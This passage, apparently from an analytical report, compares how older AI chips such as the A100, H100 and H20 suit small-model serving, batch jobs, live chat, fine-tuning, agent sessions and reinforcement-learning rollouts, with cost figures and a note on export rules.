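| Running small models | Cost and memory bandwidth | Very good |
| Batch processing | Output per dollar | Good with short prompts and a model that fits easily |
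| Live chat | Speed for each user | Good on H100s; on A100s, best with small or sparse models |
| Fine-tuning | Arithmetic speed and memory | Practical, but often dearer on A100s |
| Long agent sessions | Memory capacity and fast links | Poor for large models |

Small models need so little memory that the largest chips are often a waste. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 GB at 8 bits per parameter, so an A100 could generate up to 250 tokens per second for a single user. Nexithon Technologies cites guidance from Amazon's cloud division that the H100 produces 1.4 times as much output as the L40S, an NVIDIA chip from 2023, but costs almost 1.8 times as much. The L40S therefore gives about a quarter more output per dollar.

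Batch jobs, such as translating an archive or labelling a million product reviews, can wait, so the operator can load a chip far more heavily than a live service would allow. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Rubin system handling five requests at once produced 161 tokens per second for each user. With 1,536 requests, each user got only 32 tokens per second and the slowest tenth waited more than nine seconds for a first token, but total output was 61 times as high. Those delays don't matter for an overnight job, and the operator can run a power-hungry old chip when electricity is cheap.

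For live chat, the least demanding service level in Artificial Analysis' test is 20 tokens per second and the next is 60. A single A100 running the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits could just reach 20, but neither a single A100 nor a single H100 could reach 60. Operators can raise the maximum speed by splitting the model across several chips or by using a sparse model, which reads fewer parameters for each token.

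Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, for instance on a hospital's records. Some methods leave the original parameters unchanged and train only a small set of added ones, so the job may fit on one server and avoid the problems of large clusters. Fine-tuning is still training, so its speed depends on how fast the chips do arithmetic. A job that takes eight H100s ten hours would take eight A100s about 32 hours at 16 bits. At Spheron's rental prices, it would cost about $416 on the A100s and $232 on the H100s. A university that already owns the A100s would have no reason to rent H100s unless it was in a hurry.

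Ornn and Epoch AI appear to disagree about agents. Ornn groups long-running agents with batch jobs as work that tolerates delay and can run on any hardware. Agents often do tolerate delay, since nobody watches one that runs overnight. But tolerating delay doesn't reduce the memory that each session needs, and a heavily loaded old server runs out of memory first. Old chips can run agents economically if the model is small or the histories are short, but Ornn has not shown that they can do so with the largest models.

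### How older chips can help frontier developers

Older chips can help train new models through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and a training step makes the successful approaches more likely. These attempts are called *rollouts*, and generating them is inference. Each server can work on its own problems, so a developer can generate rollouts on A100s or H100s, even in another data centre, and keep its newest chips for the training step.

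The two groups of chips still have to exchange data. The rollout servers send back their answers, which are small, and need a new copy of the model after each update. For a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, that copy is 1 TB and takes 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If the servers update too rarely or work too slowly, the newest chips either wait for answers or learn from ones produced by an outdated version of the model. Old and new chips can also round numbers differently, so the model producing the answers may behave slightly differently from the one in training.

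In reinforcement learning, an H100 is much better suited to short mathematics questions than to coding tasks that run for hundreds of steps, because rollouts for those coding tasks are long agent sessions. Ornn lists reinforcement learning among the jobs that can use any hardware but does not test this. The argument is sound for short problems, but developers training agents will want much of the same new hardware for rollouts as for serving customers.

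Older chips can also take over routine work from newer ones. Suppose a developer uses half of its 10,000 B200s to serve short chats and the other half for research and training. About 12,000 H100s could serve the chats instead, whether arithmetic or bandwidth is the limit, which would double the number of B200s available for research and training. The H100s would draw about 15 MW, not counting cooling. Long agent sessions would require many more H100s for each newer chip replaced. By Epoch AI's index, it would take roughly 65,000 H100s to replace 5,000 B300s in eight-chip servers.

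Leading developers may therefore have less to gain than the chat example suggests. Quilici and colleagues say that agents now dominate the traffic of live AI services. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 also went to experiments, according to media reports that Epoch AI reviewed. Only a minority of its chips could therefore have been serving customers. Suitable work is more common outside the top laboratories. Epoch AI suggests that much of the world's remaining compute runs open models or other kinds of AI, such as recommender systems and image generators.

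Freeing better chips from routine work is more valuable for Chinese developers because they can't simply order more new ones. Ant's researchers complained that serving customers at busy times took chips away from training. When bandwidth is the limit, each H20 that takes over this work can free about one H100 or H800, even though the H20's arithmetic is much slower. Export rules that allow chips suited to inference can therefore also increase a country's training capacity, up to the number of better chips that would otherwise be serving customers.
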